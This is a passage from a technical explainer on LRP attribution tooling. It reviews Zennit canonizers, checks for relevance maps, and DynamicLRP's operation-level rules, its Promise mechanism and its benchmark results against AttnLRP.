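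Other canonizers merge batch normalisation into neighbouring layers. The general-purpose version, `SequentialMergeBatchNorm`, looks for neighbours in the model's list of modules. If the network runs its modules in a different order, neighbours in the list may not run consecutively. Users can instead name the pairs to merge.

DenseNet needs more than this because of its layer order. A Zennit user reports in a discussion on the project's GitHub page that DenseNet's maps are wrong without a canonizer, and only slightly better with the ε rule in the normalisation layers.

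Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* suggests rewriting a module that mixes several operations as smaller modules if the user controls the code, and writing a canonizer otherwise. If the operations do not separate into modules with suitable rules, the module may need a custom rule. DynamicLRP avoids much of this work by matching individual operations.

Zennit reverses the changes when the analysis ends. A user who saves the model's weights before then will save the rewritten version.

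### Checks for users

**Compare the outputs.** If the canonizers change the model's outputs, the map explains a different function.

**List the layers without a rule.** In Zennit, a short loop can do this:

```
with composite.context(model) as m:
    notes = {}
    for name, module in m.named_modules():
        rule = composite.mapping(notes, name, module)
        if rule is None and not list(module.children()):
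            print(name, type(module).__name__)
```

The loop runs inside the composite's context so that it includes modules added by canonizers. Max-pooling layers will appear in the list, and the gradient is correct for them. Convolutions, dense layers and normalisation layers should not appear. The list omits operations outside modules, such as a plain `+` or a function call. In iNNvestigate, a user can run each condition on every layer and count the matches. A layer with no matches gets the gradient. If a layer has two or more, the result depends on an order that Alber does not specify.

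The values in the map should sum to the starting value, which may be 1 instead of the class score. By default, Zennit's rules include biases in the denominator, which can change the total. Setting `zero_params='bias'` leaves them out. A large ε or the αβ rule can also change the total. If none of these explains the error, comparing the sums layer by layer shows where it begins. A total that doubles at each skip connection suggests that the addition there has no rule.

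In a ReLU network, a user can temporarily apply the ε rule with a very small ε to every layer with weights and check that the map matches gradient × input. For the two to match, the biases must stay in the denominator and the backward pass must start from the class score. Because this test checks how relevance is divided, it can find errors that leave the total unchanged, such as the overwritten value in the skip-connection example. It does not check the rules of the final composite, so the user still needs to inspect the list of assigned rules after restoring that composite.

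## DynamicLRP: assigning rules to tensor operations

According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the library works only if every part of a model, including its activation functions, is a PyTorch module. DynamicLRP, presented by Kevin Lee, Duncan Smith-Halverson and Pablo Millan Arias in *Always Keep Your Promises* (December 2025), removes this restriction. It splits a network into the tensor operations, such as additions, matrix products and reshapes, that PyTorch records in its computation graph to calculate gradients. A plain `+` appears in this graph even if it isn't in a module of its own.

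### A short list of operations

Lee and colleagues argue that the number of module types is unlimited and that each new type may need its own rule. Many modules combine the same few operations, so layer-level libraries implement the same propagation steps repeatedly. A rule for an operation works in every architecture that uses that operation, whereas LXT, the AttnLRP library, needs separate code for each model family.

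DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, including arithmetic, convolutions, matrix products, pooling and activation functions. More than ten of these operations only rearrange, copy or select values.

Alber's 2019 view was that layers often need no finer split. This suits VGG-16, where splitting by layer barely differs from splitting by operation because PyTorch also records each convolution as a single operation. Alber expected new types of network to need mappings for their new layers, and listed attention among the unsolved challenges. An attention module combines so many operations that a single rule for it is hard to write and reuse. The case for splitting by operation is therefore much stronger for transformers than for the networks Alber was mainly explaining.

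Some of the 47 operations are as large as layers. Batch normalisation, layer normalisation and a fused form of attention each have a single entry, because PyTorch can record each as one node. If a programmer writes out layer normalisation by hand, the same calculation becomes several nodes. DynamicLRP's decomposition therefore still depends on how the programmer wrote the model.

### The values an addition does not keep

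To save memory, a framework keeps only the forward values that its gradients need. PyTorch keeps a and b for a product a·b, whose derivatives are b and a, but not for a sum a + b, whose derivatives are both 1. LRP needs both numbers to divide the sum's relevance between them, so the values it needs may be missing when the backward pass reaches an addition.

Lee and colleagues list five other operations with this problem: sums over a tensor, means, concatenation, stacking, and splitting a tensor into slices.

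autoLRP, another operation-level library for PyTorch, saves the missing values during the forward pass by replacing a few operations with versions that store what the rules need. DynamicLRP leaves the forward pass unchanged and recovers the values afterwards from other parts of the graph, using objects called Promises to manage the search.

### How a Promise works

Suppose a network computes v = a + b, where a = 3 is an input and b = −h is the negative of a ReLU's output, h = 1. The sum is 2, and a relevance of 2 arrives at the addition. PyTorch has stored h, because the ReLU's gradient depends on it, but it has not stored −h. DynamicLRP handles the addition in four steps:

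1. **Defer.** The program creates a Promise that holds the relevance of 2 and has empty places for the two missing values. It starts one search, called a branch, for each value.
2. **Search onward.** Each branch continues through the graph towards the input until it finds an operation whose output PyTorch has stored. The branch for b first meets the negation, which has no stored output. It records how to compute a negation and how to pass relevance back through one, then moves on to the ReLU, where it finds h = 1.
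3. **Rebuild.** The program applies the recorded negation to h and obtains b = −1. The other branch finds a = 3 directly at the input.
4. **Catch up.** With both values available, the program divides the relevance. The rule in the paper uses absolute values, so a receives 1.5 and b receives 0.5. The program sends the 0.5 through the recorded rule for negation and continues from the ReLU.

The search always succeeds if the model's input tracks gradients, because every path in the graph then ends at an input or a parameter, whose value is available.

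If a branch reaches another addition before it reaches a stored value, the program creates a second Promise under the first. It recovers the lower addition's inputs and adds them to get the value that the upper addition was missing. Relevance then flows from the upper addition to the lower one.

### Deadlock at skip connections

Like other backends, DynamicLRP normally waits until relevance has arrived from every later operation that used a tensor before it processes that tensor. At a skip connection this rule conflicts with the search. In the skip-connection network from the previous section, the addition is v = x + h, and x also feeds the hidden layer that produces h. Three steps now block one another:

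- The addition needs the values of x and h before it can divide its relevance.
- The program finds h at the ReLU, but it cannot send relevance into the hidden layer until the addition has divided it.
- The value of x is available at the input, but the program does not process the input until relevance has arrived from the hidden layer.

Lee and colleagues break this deadlock with a Pre-Promise, which reads the value of x early without processing the input. At first, the Pre-Promise carries values up to the addition but no relevance down to x. This lets the addition divide its relevance and the hidden layer pass on its share. Once everything has arrived at x, the program lets the Pre-Promise carry relevance too and adds the two contributions.

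ResNets and transformers have skip connections throughout, so the method needs this solution. Without the delay in the last step, the program could process x before the hidden layer's relevance arrives and leave that relevance out of the map.

### Time and memory

Lee and colleagues prove that the running time has the same order of growth as an ordinary backward pass. When searches meet, they merge into one, so no operation lies inside more than one branch, and total recomputation cannot exceed the size of the network. The program can also save the search paths after one run and reuse them in later ones.

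DynamicLRP's memory bound is less clear. In the theorem, the bound is the number of operations that can create Promises times the size of the largest stored activation. The end of the proof replaces the number of operations with the combined length of the searches. In a fine-tuned version of the language model Flan-T5-large, there are 847 such operations, and the combined search length is 2,972. The first bound fits the mechanism better, because a Promise stores its own values and relevances but not every intermediate result of its search. Even that bound assumes a fixed number of values per Promise, although a concatenation can have any number of inputs.

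Fine-tuning with adapters, which are small trainable components, nearly doubled the number of operations in Flan-T5-large, from 5,713 to 10,897. The number of Promises rose only from 798 to 847, so a larger graph does not necessarily need many more Promises.

A bound on growth says little about the actual speed, which Lee and colleagues measured separately:

| Network | Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
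|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 156.83 | 0.89 GB |
| VGG-16 | LRP in Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient × input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |

DynamicLRP was about a quarter slower than Zennit on VGG-16 and about 60% faster than AttnLRP on the vision transformer. It needed over 60% more memory than either. The gradient methods were six to seven times as fast as DynamicLRP. AttnLRP can also run as a modified gradient, so a more efficient implementation of it might be faster than DynamicLRP on the transformer.

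### Operations still need a choice of rule

For a sum c = a + b with relevance R_c, the paper's example of an addition rule gives a the share

R_a = R_c·|a| / (|a| + |b|),

and gives b the rest. For 3 + (−1) = 2 with a relevance of 2, this is where the 1.5 and 0.5 come from. The basic LRP rule uses signed values and gives 3 and −1. Under the absolute-value rule, the −1 receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum, a fault that Bach and colleagues had already described for dense layers.

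The absolute-value rule is more stable because its shares never exceed 1, while signed shares become very large when the two values nearly cancel. This stability is an advantage in deep networks, which have many additions.

The skip-connection network shows what this stability can cost. At x = (3, −1), the hidden values are (4, 2), the sums are v = (7, 1) and the output is −5. The table uses the basic rule in the two layers with weights and changes only the rule for addition:

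| Relevance | Signed sharing | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer to v | (−7, 2) | (−7, 2) |
| Addition to x | (−3, −2) | (−3, 0.67) |
| Addition to h | (−4, 4) | (−4, 1.33) |
| Hidden layer to x | (3, −3) | (−1, −1.67) |
| **Map for (x₁, x₂)** | **(0, −5)** | **(−4, −1)** |

Near this input the output equals 5x₂, so a small change in x₁ has no effect. The absolute-value rule still gives x₁ four fifths of the relevance. Both maps add up to −5.

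Released code may apply a different rule from the one in its paper. To check an installed version of DynamicLRP, a user can run it on a model that only adds its two inputs. With inputs of 3 and −1 and a starting relevance of 2, the relevance map shows which rule the program applies.

Lee and colleagues call the operation-level and layer-level views mathematically equivalent, because a layer is just a group of operations. This is true of the forward pass and the gradient, but most LRP rules give different results when the split changes, as they did for batch normalisation. The same happens in the earlier normalisation example, which divides (3, 4) by its length of 5 and explains the first entry of the result, 0.6:

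- If the whole step is one part and the rule detaches the divisor, the map is (0.6, 0).
- If the step consists of separate operations and the multiplication by 1/5 uses AttnLRP's product rule, the first input and the factor 1/5 each receive 0.3. The factor's share goes back to the sum of squares, 9 + 16, which divides it into 0.108 and 0.192. The map is (0.408, 0.192).

The scores in each map add up to 0.6. The second map gives the second input a positive score, although raising that input lowers the first output. An operation-level program also takes the grouping of factors from the code, and You and colleagues showed that this grouping affects AttnLRP's product rule.

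An operation's type, like a layer's type, is not always enough to choose its rule. In attention, for example, the rule may depend on which factor of a product contains the softmax weights. autoLRP analyses the graph to label such factors, and users can then choose between AttnLRP's rules and detaching. They can also override the default rule for any type of operation.

autoLRP stops with an error when no configuration entry covers an operation, whereas Zennit and iNNvestigate silently fall back on the gradient.

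### What node coverage measures

To test how widely the 47 rules apply, Lee and colleagues counted the operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations, without any code written for a particular architecture. The counts for the individual models add up to 30,865, but coverage is above 99.99% with either total. The one operation without a rule, in the speech model Wav2Vec2, computes a convolution's weights from stored parameters, so it is not on the path from the audio to the output.

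This is good evidence that a short list of operations is enough for many current architectures. The list may still grow, because programmers write custom operations for speed. For example, fast implementations of Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrence instead of attention, run the recurrence as a custom operation not among the 47. DynamicLRP covered all 3,421 nodes of a Mamba model, which suggests the test used a slower version built from standard operations.

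Node coverage measures only whether each operation has a rule. A program that divided relevance equally at every operation could also reach 100%, but its maps would be useless. Lee and colleagues tested attribution quality on only five of the 15 models in the coverage test, plus BERT. They did not test the maps for ResNet-50, which are sensitive to both the addition rule and the decomposition because the network has skip connections and batch normalisation.

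### Tests of the attributions

The image tests used 3,800 photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for VGG-16, and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for ViT-B/16. As in the AttnLRP tests, the score is the area between the two removal curves, and higher is better. Lee and colleagues removed parts of each image by blurring them. For Llama 3.2, a language model with about a billion parameters, they masked one token at a time. The second column shows the better of Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, a related method that averages over several reference inputs:

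| Test | Best of the two gradient methods | Existing LRP implementation | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNette | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2, film reviews | 2.61 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |

The existing implementation is Zennit's LRP for VGG-16 and AttnLRP for the other models.

The finer split probably explains little of DynamicLRP's small lead on VGG-16. This network is a simple chain in which operations and layers almost coincide, so DynamicLRP and Zennit should return nearly the same map if they use the same rules and parameters. The lead also comes entirely from removing the least relevant pixels first. Removing the most relevant pixels first gave a measured drop of 2.65 for DynamicLRP, 2.72 for Zennit and 2.87 for SmoothGrad, compared with 2.40 for removing pixels in random order.

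The vision transformer result is better evidence for DynamicLRP, because this network has many additions and products outside its simple layers. DynamicLRP's general rules for operations ranked the patches as well as AttnLRP's specialised implementation did.

On Llama 3.2, AttnLRP was clearly better than DynamicLRP in both tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that DynamicLRP spreads relevance over equally influential tokens, while rank-based measures favour AttnLRP's sharper peaks. This explanation is incomplete, because the test uses only the order of the tokens, and flattening the scores without changing that order would not change the result. AttnLRP must therefore have ranked the tokens better by this measure. The difference may come from the rules, since DynamicLRP used the γ rule with γ = 1 here, which strongly reduces the influence of negative weights, whereas Achtibat and colleagues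 had good results with the ε rule in language models.

Three further tests used models that answer questions by selecting words from a text. Lee and colleagues checked whether the most relevant token outside the question was part of the correct answer. For BERT, it was in 57.9% of cases with DynamicLRP and 51.7% with AttnLRP. DynamicLRP reached 93.7% on RoBERTa-large and 95.1% on Flan-T5-large, but was compared only with Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP on these models because the AttnLRP software did not support them.

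Lee and colleagues point out that these percentages partly measure how often the model is right, so they also checked whether the top token was part of the answer the model chose, right or wrong. For BERT, it was 98.6% of the time with DynamicLRP and 80.5% with AttnLRP. For RoBERTa-large, the paper gives 88.9% in its main results and 97.47% in its detailed results. The lower number is probably a copying error, because it matches a stricter score for the top two tokens.

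A high score on this second check shows that the map highlights the words the model chose, but not that it explains the choice. BERT and RoBERTa score each token as a possible start or end of the answer, and skip connections carry that token's own vector almost directly to its score. A map can therefore pass by highlighting the answer while missing the surrounding words that made it the right choice.
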